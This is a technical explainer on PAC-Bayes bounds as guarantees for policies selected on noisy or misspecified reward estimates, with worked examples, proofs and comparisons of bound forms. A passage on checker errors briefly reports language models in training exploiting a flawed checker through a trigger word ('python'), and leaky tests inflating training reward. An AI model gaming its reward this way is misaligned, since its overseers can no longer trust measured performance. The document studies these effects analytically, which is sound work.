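# PAC-Bayes bounds as guarantees for policies learned from uncertain rewards

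## Why does a policy chosen on estimated rewards do worse than it looked?

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that limit how much the measured performance of something chosen from data can differ from its true performance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, and "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions, a prior and a posterior, that each bound compares. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson began this line of work in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind soon afterwards. Most of the literature concerns the error rates of classifiers, but the same mathematics applies when someone picks a policy because it earned high rewards in a sample and wants to know how much of that reward will remain beyond the sample.

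### Rewards, states and policies

A help desk run by software, for example, handles requests that are in one of two states, new or reopened. In each state the software can take one of two actions, sending a standard reply or passing the request to a technician. The reply settles a new request with probability 0.7, and otherwise the request comes back as reopened. A technician settles every request. The reward is the number the operator wants to be high. It is 1 when the reply settles the request and 0.6 when a technician does, because technicians cost money. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

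A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. One policy sends the standard reply to every new request and passes every reopened one to a technician. Its expected total reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, while calling the technician at once earns 0.6. A policy that sends the reply to a new request with probability 0.9 and otherwise calls the technician at once earns 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.852.

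All these figures are true rewards, which are easy to calculate only because the example gives the probabilities. A real operator doesn't know the 0.7, so they try things, count successes and use an estimated reward instead. An estimated reward is a stand-in for the true reward, computed from data or from a model fitted to data.

### The selection effect

A simplified version of the problem has one state and one decision. The operator has ten wordings of the standard reply. Each settles exactly half of all requests, so each has a true reward of 0.5, but the operator does not know this. The operator tries each wording on 25 requests, records whether each request was settled, and adopts the wording that settled the largest share. Each share is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, meaning that its average over many repetitions is 0.5. Its standard error, the typical size of its deviation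 from 0.5, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1.

The winning share is about 0.65 on average. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest of ten draws from a normal distribution as 3.078 standard deviations. By symmetry, the largest draw is expected to lie half that distance, 1.54 standard deviations, above the mean. For a hundred draws the distance is 5.015, so the best-looking of a hundred equally good wordings has an estimate of about 0.75 on average. The adopted wording still settles only half of all requests. The whole excess comes from taking the maximum, since no single measurement was faulty. Going from ten candidates to a hundred added only 0.10, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Without that slow growth, useful guarantees over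 large sets of policies would be unlikely.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis. It showed that a decision-maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard errors. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one, so the effect fades much more slowly than that figure suggested. For three wordings with true values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected figure of 0.54 means that the operator picks the best wording 73% of the time and the winner looks about 0.05 better than it is.

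*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two measures of the shortfall. The first is how far the winner's estimate lies above the winner's own true mean, and the second is how far it lies above the mean of the truly best option. The guarantees in this report address the first, since they concern what the adopted policy will earn. Such a guarantee can hold even when a better policy was available.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in large language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The loop's final score exceeded this held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by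 1 to 5 points with 256. This case is messier than the ten wordings, since the loop reuses its items from round to round and most rewrites after the first did harm, but the excess shrinks with more items, as the simple calculation predicts.

A policy fixed in advance has no such bias. Suppose the operator settles on the fourth wording before collecting any data. Its share of yeses will be too high in some samples and too low in others, and the errors cancel on average, however the other nine wordings perform. Choosing the wording with the highest share favors estimates that are too high, so the errors no longer cancel. This happens even with one alternative to the current choice. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single candidate that is truly worse than the current choice by one standard error. Its measured gain is right on average across all samples, but when the candidate appears better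 and the loop accepts it, the measured gain exceeds the true one by about 1.53 standard errors on average.

The problem comes from scoring a policy on the same data used to choose it. The obvious remedy is to choose on one part of the data and score on another. Hu and Tang found that scoring on 64 fresh items removes the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Holding data back also leaves less for choosing the policy. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) point out in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* that, strictly speaking, anyone who adjusts an algorithm after seeing its test results needs a new test set. A PAC-Bayes bound instead uses all the data for both choosing and scoring, and subtracts a margin from the score to account for the choice.

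### Noise and misspecification

The errors so far are reward noise, which is error in the estimated reward that averages to zero and shrinks with more samples. If the operator tries each wording on 2,500 requests instead of 25, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the highest estimate among ten equally good wordings is about 0.515.

Suppose instead that the operator never learns whether a request was settled, only whether the customer clicked a button marked "solved". One wording makes the button cover the page, and customers click it to get it out of the way. That wording settles 40% of requests but gets clicks on 60%. Its estimated reward varies around 0.6 after 25 requests and is almost exactly 0.6 after 25,000. This is reward misspecification, a systematic error that more samples of the same kind do not remove. Extra data make the operator more certain of the wrong choice, and a held-out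 set of clicks has the same error as the first set.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large the overestimate can be. The paper tests the usual evaluation method, which fits a model to past outcomes and scores the new policy with the model's predictions, on a synthetic version of a real problem: assigning refugees to cities to raise employment. No policy in the synthetic version could do better than random assignment, yet the method gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem report gains of 22 to 75%. The synthetic result does not prove those gains false, and one of the teams has since developed estimates that do not rely on such a model. But of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues collected from one leading journal, 53 scored their policies with the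 usual method.

Their analysis also includes a kind of error that fits neither definition neatly. Flexible models need regularisation, which pulls predictions towards cautious values where data are thin. The resulting error fades as data accumulate, but at any given sample size it does not average to zero, and a policy that favours cases with little data can exploit it. Splitting the sample does not remove this error, so in practice it belongs with misspecification until data are plentiful.

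Both random and systematic errors occur when developers train language models on answers that an automatic checker marks right or wrong. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random marking errors slow training but don't change its end point, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the difference between those two acceptance rates is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. Systematic errors can do more harm. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker wrongly accepted answers whenever a trigger, "python", was present, and training collapsed. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited it. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy cannot use them to gain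 reward. In one of its cases, leaky tests for programming problems inflated the training reward but left held-out accuracy unchanged. The estimated reward was still wrong, and any guarantee computed from it would have been wrong by the same amount.

The two errors therefore need different guarantees. The number of samples and the range of the reward determine how large the error from noise is likely to be, so a theorem can give a margin for it. No theorem about sampling limits the gap between clicks and settled requests, so someone has to measure that gap on cases where the truth is known or assume a limit on it.

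### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

A margin for selection needs a measure of how much selection took place, and the number of candidates is a crude one. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, observes that what matters is the richness of the set, since similar candidates tend to get lucky estimates together. A hundred wordings that differ by a comma offer far fewer chances of a fluke than a hundred unrelated ones.

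PAC-Bayes bounds measure selection by comparing two distributions. The prior, P, is a distribution over policies, actions or parameters that the analyst fixes before seeing the data used in the bound. It need not express anyone's belief, and Frey and colleagues describe it as a parameter that can otherwise be chosen arbitrarily. A poor prior weakens the guarantee but does not make it false. The posterior, Q, is any distribution chosen after seeing the data. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses that Q is unrestricted, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics the posterior follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. For example, the operator might put all the probability on the best-looking wording, or spread it over the top three.

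The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average under Q of ln(Q/P). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Take two actions, a prior that gives each a probability of 0.5, and a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the posterior Q equals the prior P, the divergence is zero. If Q puts all its probability on one of the two actions, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693. Exchanging Q and P in the example changes the divergence to 0.511. The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under P.

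If M candidates have equal prior probability, a posterior that puts all its probability on one of them has a divergence of ln M from the prior. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes this as the penalty for learning which of M predictors is best. For the ten wordings, the divergence is 2.30 nats and the average overestimate is 0.15. If an operator ignores the data and picks a wording at random, both are zero. If the operator picks the best-looking wording half the time and a random one the other half, the best-looking wording gets a probability of 0.55 and the others get 0.05 each. The divergence is then 0.63 nats, and the average overestimate halves to 0.077. Spreading the choice also helps with near-duplicates. If fifty of a hundred wordings are almost the same and all look good, a posterior spread evenly over the fifty has a divergence of only ln 2 =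 0.69, compared with ln 100 = 4.61 for a posterior that picks one.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers

Each guarantee comes with a small failure rate, δ, that the analyst is willing to accept. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares the resulting probability to that of a confidence interval, which also refers to the random draw of the data set. With δ = 0.05, if the operator repeated the procedure many times with fresh requests, the stated limit would be true in at least 95% of the repetitions. In any single repetition, it is either true or false. The probability assumes that the kind of request stays the same, and a limit computed from clicks applies only to clicks.

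For a wording fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward is no lower than the estimate minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of yes/no outcomes. For 25 outcomes and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.245. As Alquier notes, the inequality does not apply to a candidate picked with the same data. A wording truly worth 0.5 breaks the limit only if it gets 19 or more yeses out of 25, which has a probability of 0.7%, well below the permitted 5%. But among a hundred such wordings, at least one breaks the limit in about 52% of data sets, and the operator then adopts one that does, because it has the highest score. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so it still applies to one chosen after seeing the data, and its margin widens with KL(Q‖P) to allow for that choice.

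## How does a PAC-Bayes bound limit the gap between measured and true reward?

Suppose an operator has a set of policies and, for each one, the rewards it earned on n independent requests, all between 0 and 1. Let R(π) be the true reward of a policy π, and let r̂(π) be its estimated reward, the average of those n figures. For a posterior Q over policies, R(Q) and r̂(Q) are the averages of R(π) and r̂(π) over policies drawn from Q. Before looking at the data, the operator fixes a prior P, a failure rate δ and a positive number λ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

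r̂(Q) − R(Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

This is one of the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds. Alquier credits it in essence to a preprint by Olivier Catoni, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for rewards. Subtracting the right-hand side from the estimated reward gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward.

R(Q) is the average reward the operator gets by drawing a fresh policy from Q to follow for each request. When each request calls for a single decision, this is the same as following one policy whose action probabilities are the averages under Q. If the operator instead draws one policy and keeps it, that policy's average reward may be lower than R(Q). Alquier also gives a bound for this case, in which ln(Q(π)/P(π)) for the drawn policy replaces the KL divergence, and δ is the probability that the bound fails over the random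 draw of the policy as well as the data.

### The change-of-measure inequality

The main tool in the proof is an inequality that has nothing to do with data. Let h be any function that gives each policy a number, and write E_Q[h] for its average over policies drawn from Q. Then, for every Q,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^h].

The inequality turns knowledge about an average under P into a limit on an average under Q, and the KL divergence is the price of the exchange. To prove it, define a third distribution G, which gives each policy the probability P(π)e^h(π)/E_P[e^h]. Writing out the definition of KL divergence shows that

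KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[h] + ln E_P[e^h].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, and moving E_Q[h] to the other side gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when Q equals G.

In the earlier two-action example, the posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.368 nats from an even prior. If h is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, its average under Q is 0.9, which is below the limit of 0.368 + ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.988. For this h, G gives the first action a probability of 0.731, so the average of h under G is also 0.731, which equals the limit for G.

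According to Alquier, Kullback already knew the result for finite sets, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2011) traces the result to statistical physics and information theory and calls it the basis of PAC-Bayesian analysis.

### The proof

The remaining steps of the proof are to choose a suitable h and show that the average of e^h under P is rarely large. The examples here use n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 250.

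Start with a single policy π that does not depend on the data. Its overestimate, r̂(π) − R(π), averages zero over repeated data sets. The exponential of λ times the overestimate averages more than one, because exponentials magnify positive errors more than they shrink negative ones. Hoeffding's lemma limits how much more. For one reward U between 0 and 1, it states that the average of e^(t(U − E[U])) is at most e^(t²/8). With n independent rewards the exponentials multiply, and setting t = λ/n gives

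E[e^(λ(r̂(π) − R(π)))] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)),

where the average is over data sets. With the running figures the right-hand side is e^7.81, or about 2,470.

This limit is the same for every policy, so it still holds after averaging over policies drawn from the prior P. For a given data set, let A be the average of e^(λ(r̂(π) − R(π))) under P. Because P does not depend on the data, the order of averaging over policies and data sets does not matter, so the average of A over data sets is also at most 2,470.

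By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, A is at most 20 × 2,470, or about 49,400, in at least 95% of data sets.

Applying the change-of-measure inequality with h = λ(r̂(π) − R(π)) gives λ(r̂(Q) − R(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln A. In the 95% of data sets where A is small enough, ln A is at most 10.81, so the gap is at most (KL(Q‖P) + 10.81)/250. For a posterior with a divergence of 5 nats, the gap is at most 0.063. In general, ln A is at most ln(1/δ) + λ²/(8n), and dividing the inequality by λ gives the bound.

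Chance enters this argument only through the number A, which depends on the data, the prior and λ but not on Q. On a data set where A is small, the last step is algebra and holds for all posteriors together, so the operator can try a million posteriors, keep the best and quote the same guarantee. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, points out that such guarantees have the practical benefit of staying valid when the search for a good candidate is incomplete. A poor search lowers the reward of the chosen posterior, but the limit on the gap still holds.

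Hoeffding's lemma also applies to each policy separately, so it holds whether the operator tried all the policies on the same requests or each on its own set.

Without the step that uses Markov's inequality, the proof limits the average gap over data sets, and the ln(1/δ) term disappears. Alquier also derives this version, and the ten equally good wordings of the standard reply provide a check on it. Choosing the best-looking wording after trying each on 25 requests gives a divergence of ln 10, so with the best λ the average overestimate is at most √(ln 10/50) = 0.21. The actual average was 0.15. For the operator who picks the best-looking wording only half the time, the limit is 0.11 and the actual average was 0.077. In both cases the limit is about 40% above the actual average.

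### Why λ comes before the data

A larger λ reduces the amount each nat of divergence adds to the limit but increases the other term, λ/(8n). The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), and the gap is then at most √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 253 for a divergence of 5 nats and about 651 for 50 nats. A wrong guess loosens the limit. If an operator fixes λ at 250 and ends up with a divergence of 50 nats, the limit is 0.243 instead of 0.163. If the operator fixes λ at 650 and ends up with 5 nats, it is 0.094 instead of 0.063.

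The proof requires λ to be fixed before looking at the data, because A depends on λ. This rules out choosing Q from the data, computing its divergence and then inserting the best λ. For each value of λ, up to 5% of possible data sets are unlucky, and these can differ from one value to another. Someone who picks λ afterwards could therefore pick a value for which their data are unlucky. This is the same selection effect as before, with values of λ in place of policies. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) warns against tuning λ by gradient descent along with the rest of the model, since that makes λ random when the theorem assumes it is fixed.

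The usual remedy is to list k candidate values in advance and give each a failure rate of δ/k. The chance that the bound fails for at least one of them is at most δ, so the operator may use whichever value gives the lowest limit. This replaces ln(1/δ) in the bound with ln(k/δ). With ten values, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, the increase is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The limit becomes 0.072 for a divergence of 5 and 0.166 for 50, not far from the unattainable 0.063 and 0.163.

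The penalty depends on how the list is spaced. Alquier compares a list of all whole numbers from 1 to n, which has a penalty of ln n, with one in which each value is e times the last, which has a penalty of about ln ln n. Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) allows unequal shares of the failure rate, so that plausible values carry a smaller penalty than implausible ones. It also notes that such an argument can cover only countably many values.

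People still apply these bounds this way. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) computes the best posterior for each λ on a list and keeps the posterior and λ with the best bound, which includes a penalty for the length of the list. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for policies that choose experiments, but notes that evaluating the bound may be infeasible when its constants are unknown. Its experiments instead train a separate policy for each of several values of λ and compare them, which is a reasonable way to find a good policy but not a formal tuning rule.

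λ also affects which posterior an operator would want. For a fixed λ, the Q with the best guarantee gives each policy its prior probability times e^(λr̂(π)), rescaled to sum to one. This is the G of the change-of-measure inequality, with λ as the inverse temperature, and a bad choice of λ then harms the policy itself as well as the certificate.

### Three standard forms

McAllester found a bound without λ. Alquier traces the first version for general sets of candidates to McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*. The 2003 paper has better constants, and with those constants, 1,000 samples and a divergence of 5, the gap is at most 0.092. The form now in use appears in lecture slides by Alquier (2024), *PAC-Bayes bounds*. For rewards it reads

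R(Q) ≥ r̂(Q) − √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Suppose the operator's posterior has an estimated reward of 0.98, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then 7.14. If the divergence is 5 nats, the gap is at most √(12.14/2,000) = 0.078, which guarantees a true reward of about 0.90. If the divergence is 50 nats, the gap is at most √(57.14/2,000) = 0.169, and the guarantee falls to 0.81. Multiplying the divergence by ten only slightly more than doubles the limit on the gap, partly because of the square root and partly because the 7.14 does not change.

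The 0.90 is pessimistic, and the reason lies in Hoeffding's lemma, which treats every reward as if it were as variable as a fair coin. A yes/no reward with a mean of 0.98 has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the coin. The second standard form makes use of this. It measures the gap with the KL divergence between two coins,

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which grows much faster for a given difference when p is near 0 or 1. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, developed the bound in this form, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, improved it to

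kl(r̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The proof is nearly the same as before, with h = n × kl(r̂(π)‖R(π)) in place of λ times the overestimate. Maurer's result replaces Hoeffding's lemma. It shows that, for any true reward, the average of e^h over data sets is at most 2√n when n is at least 8. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the averages r̂(Q) and R(Q) is no larger than the average divergence, so a bound on the average divergence applies to it too.

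In the example, the right-hand side is 12.14/1,000 = 0.0121. The guaranteed reward is the lowest q for which kl(0.98‖q) is at most this value. No formula gives q directly, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. At q = 0.95, kl is 0.0305 − 0.0183 = 0.0121, so the guarantee is 0.95. The square-root form would need about 7,300 samples to give the same guarantee. With a divergence of 50, the Seeger–Maurer guarantee falls to 0.893.

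The square-root form follows from the Seeger–Maurer form through Pinsker's inequality, which states that kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², so it is never tighter. The two nearly agree when the estimated reward is close to 0.5, where the example's gap would be 0.0774 in the Seeger–Maurer form and 0.0779 in the square-root form. They differ most when the estimated reward is exactly 1. The Seeger–Maurer gap is then about 0.012 and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the square-root gap is still 0.078. A useful compromise, which Alquier attributes to Tolstikhin and Seldin, replaces kl with an explicit approximation. If b is the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer form, the gap is at most √(2(1 − r̂(Q))b) + 2b. In the example, this guarantees a true reward of at least 0.934.

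Maurer's version of the bound has 2√n inside the logarithm, where an earlier version had 2n. For 10,000 samples, this change cuts the failure probability of the same limit from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer also showed that the average of e^h is at least √n for yes/no outcomes, so removing the term altogether would take a completely different argument. Other bounds avoid the term by multiplying the KL divergence by a constant greater than one, which makes them looser when the divergence is large.

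Catoni's form is the third, and it avoids the 2√n by keeping a fixed λ. The linear bound at the start of this section is its simple version. The sharper version in Catoni's 2007 monograph uses the exact exponential average of a yes/no outcome where the simple version uses Hoeffding's limit. In terms of rewards, it reads

R(Q) ≥ 1 − [1 − e^(−c)]/[1 − e^(−λ/n)], where c = (λ/n)(1 − r̂(Q)) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n.

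For the same λ, it is never looser than the linear version. The table shows the true reward that each form guarantees in the example.

| Form | KL = 5 | KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root (McAllester) | 0.902 | 0.811 |
| Seeger–Maurer | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| Linear, λ = 250 | 0.917 | 0.737 |
| Catoni, λ = 800 | 0.957 | 0.879 |
| Catoni, best of λ = 200, 400, 800, 1,600 | 0.954 | 0.896 |

With λ = 800, Catoni's form gives a tighter bound than the Seeger–Maurer form at a divergence of 5 and a looser one at 50. The guess need not be very accurate, since any λ between 400 and 1,600 gives a bound above 0.950 at a divergence of 5. Using a list of four values adds ln 4 = 1.4 nats, but is still slightly better than the Seeger–Maurer form at both divergences, because the 2√n in that form adds 4.1 nats. The advantage is small and depends on having a rough idea of the divergence beforehand. Someone without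 one can safely use the Seeger–Maurer form.

A fourth form is also unlikely to improve much on all three. Alquier describes a theorem of Germain and colleagues in which any convex function can measure the gap between estimated and true reward, with the Seeger–Maurer and Catoni forms as special cases. Later work on the theorem suggests that, ignoring the 2√n term, no function gives a smaller bound on average than the Seeger–Maurer form. Large improvements therefore have to come from a smaller divergence or more data.

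### Comparison with a union bound

The traditional way to account for selection among M policies is a union bound. The operator applies Hoeffding's inequality to each policy with a failure probability of δ/M. With probability at least 1 − δ, all M limits hold at once, so the chosen policy has a gap of at most √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

A PAC-Bayes bound with a uniform prior gives exactly the union bound's result when the posterior puts all its probability on one policy. The divergence is then ln M whichever of the M policies is chosen, so the operator knows the best λ in advance and doesn't need a list of candidate values. A divergence of 5 nats corresponds to picking one policy out of 148, and 50 nats to picking one out of about 5 × 10²¹. PAC-Bayes bounds have no advantage for choosing a single policy from a short list. For 148 policies and an estimated reward of 0.98, the union bound guarantees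 0.917, while McAllester's form guarantees 0.902.

A prior P, chosen before seeing how the policies perform, can divide the fixed failure rate δ unequally among them. If policy π gets a share P(π)δ, its limit has ln(1/P(π)) in place of ln M. McAllester presents this weighted union bound, which dates from 1998, as perhaps the simplest example of a PAC-Bayes theorem.

The KL divergence helps when many policies perform about equally well. Suppose 10,000 of a million policies share the highest estimated reward. For any one of them, the union bound contains a term of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats, and with 1,000 samples the gap is at most 0.092. A posterior spread evenly over the 10,000 has a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6 nats, and McAllester's form gives 0.077. Spreading the posterior over m equally good policies lowers the divergence by ln m nats, while McAllester's form adds ln(2√n). With 1,000 samples,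 the PAC-Bayes bound is therefore tighter once m exceeds about 63.

The simple union bound gives no limit when there are infinitely many policies. Consider policies with ten numerical parameters and a prior that draws each parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the posterior is also normal, centred at a distance of 1 from the origin, with a standard deviation of s for each parameter. Its divergence from the prior is 3.7 nats for s = 0.5 and 18.6 nats for s = 0.1, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. The operator therefore can't specify the parameters exactly and has to accept some randomness in the policy. This randomness sacrifices little reward if nearby parameter values earn nearly the same reward.

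### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that R(π) is the average of r̂(π) over data sets, so it covers reward noise but not reward misspecification. It also assumes that the operator can compute an estimated reward for every policy, which takes further work when the data include only the reward of the action taken.

Rewards must have a known range or at least light tails. If the range is C instead of 1, the second term of the linear bound becomes λC²/(8n). Flynn and colleagues state the condition more generally, requiring only that the exponential average in the proof's first step can be bounded, by Hoeffding's lemma or any other means. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ per sample, the term is λσ²/(2n). If very large errors are so common that the exponential average is infinite, this proof fails. Alquier's tutorial covers alternatives for unbounded cases, which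 either rely on weaker averages, such as the variance, or limit the influence of extreme values.

The samples must be independent, and requests after deployment must resemble those in the sample. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* relaxes the independence requirement when earlier rewards influence later actions. It uses martingales, sequences whose expected next value equals the present one. Later papers that cover other kinds of dependence include *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) and *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026).

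The number of samples must not depend on the results either. Checking the guarantee after every request and stopping when it looks good is another selection that the theorem does not cover. Haddouche and Guedj, and separately Chugg and colleagues, have proved bounds that hold for all sample sizes at once, which Flynn and colleagues describe. With these bounds, an operator can check the guarantee as often as they like.

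Finally, the prior has to be independent of the data used in the bound, because otherwise the second step of the proof could not swap the two averages. The prior does not have to be correct. Seeger distinguishes the beliefs used to build a classifier, which may be false, from the assumptions the guarantee needs, which concern only how the sample arose.

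## What makes such a bound tight or empty?

Once the operator has collected the data and chosen δ, the margin in McAllester's square-root form depends only on the KL divergence, and so on how well the prior anticipated the posterior. Policies with numerical parameters show how much this matters. Suppose the prior and the posterior are both normal distributions, with the same standard deviation σ for every parameter. The general formula for normal distributions, which Dziugaite and Roy (2017) give in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, then reduces to

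KL(Q‖P) = distance²/(2σ²),

where the distance is measured between the two centres. If training moves the centre by 10 and σ is 1, the divergence is 50 nats. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.17. If σ is 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 nats and the limit on the gap is 1.58. Rewards between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning no better than the known range of the reward. The Seeger–Maurer form always stays within the range, but for an estimated reward of 0.98 it guarantees a true reward of only 0.005.

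With a large σ, however, the posterior includes policies far from the trained one, many of which may earn less reward. The operator can also combine a wide prior with a narrow posterior, as in the earlier example with ten parameters. The distance between their centres then matters less, but every parameter adds to the KL divergence. With a prior width of 1 and a posterior width of 0.1, a million parameters add 1.8 million nats even if the centres coincide.

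Policies made of text have the same problem. Suppose a program searches for the best standard reply of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Under a uniform prior, any single reply has a divergence of 50 × ln 100,000 = 576 nats, and the bound on the gap with 1,000 samples is 0.54. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives this as a reason why uninformative priors over prompts can lead to vacuous bounds. If the prior is instead a language model's probability for each text, and the chosen reply has a typical probability of 0.1 per token, the divergence is 115 nats and the bound falls to 0.25.

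### Learning the prior from part of the data

The prior only has to be independent of the sample that the bound uses. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the operator can therefore split the data, train the prior on the first part, and compute the bound from the second part alone. The posterior may still depend on all the data.

If the operator uses 500 of the 1,000 requests to set the prior and the distance falls from 10 to 2, the divergence at σ = 0.1 becomes 200 nats, and the gap on the remaining 500 requests is at most 0.45. For an estimated reward of 0.98, the Seeger–Maurer form guarantees 0.60, which is still loose but no longer vacuous.

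Splitting the data does not always help, because each nat counts twice as much when n is halved. At σ = 1, the split improves the bound only if the distance falls from 10 to below 6.6. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that Ambroladze and colleagues, who proposed split priors in 2007, found cases where using all the data with an uninformed prior worked better.

Even someone who knew the distribution of the data might need to split it. For the linear form of the bound, the best prior fixed in advance is the average of the posteriors that the algorithm would produce over all possible data sets. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) gives a problem in which even this prior yields a vacuous bound. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in a single pass, with step size 1/t for example t. Most of each input is noise, which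 accumulates in the weights and cannot be known before the data are drawn. The first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance of that noise. Using a prior that depends on those 24 examples, and so includes their noise, gives a bound of about 15% on the error rate when the bound is computed from the other 76.

A prior can even use all the data if no single example affects it much. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves a bound for priors chosen by a differentially private algorithm, meaning that changing any one example barely changes the distribution of the algorithm's output. Such a prior behaves much as if it depended only on the distribution of the data.

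### Reusing the data in stages

An ordinary split prior wastes information. The bound treats a prior trained on 50,000 examples exactly like one trained on 50, and its sample size counts only the examples left over. The recursive method of Wu and colleagues avoids this. In terms of rewards, it starts from the identity

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P),

where P is the prior learned from the first part of the data and γ is a number such as 1/2.

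The last term contains the true reward of P. P is a posterior relative to an initial prior P₀ fixed before seeing any data, so a PAC-Bayes bound with P₀ as the prior applies to P. This bound can use all the data, including the part not used to choose P. Only the term in square brackets uses P as a prior, so only that term is limited to the second part of the data. The bracketed term compares two policies on the same requests, which can cancel much of the chance variation and allow a smaller margin.

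The operator can then split the first part again and treat P in the same way, as many times as they like. Each of the T stages gets δ/T of the failure rate. Bounds from early stages are loose but have little influence on the final one. With γ = 1/2 and eight stages, the first bound has a weight of 1/128 in the final bound.

### Bounds for neural networks

Neural networks were long a hard case for such guarantees. Dziugaite and Roy started from the finding that networks can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random. A useful bound therefore can't depend only on the size of the network and the number of examples. Langford and Caruana had computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the approach to networks with millions of parameters, trained on tens of thousands of MNIST images of handwritten digits.

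Dziugaite and Roy (2017) first trained a network in the usual way, then searched for a normal distribution around its weights that minimised the bound, adjusting the centre and width for each weight. Where the network tolerated changes to a weight, the distribution could be wide and its divergence small. The certificates, which are the numbers a bound yields for one trained model on one data set, limited the error to between 16% and 22% on a two-class image task. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, this guarantees a true reward of at least 0.78 to 0.84. These bounds were non-vacuous, which was the achievement, but they were much looser than the limit of about 3% from an ordinary test on held-out images.

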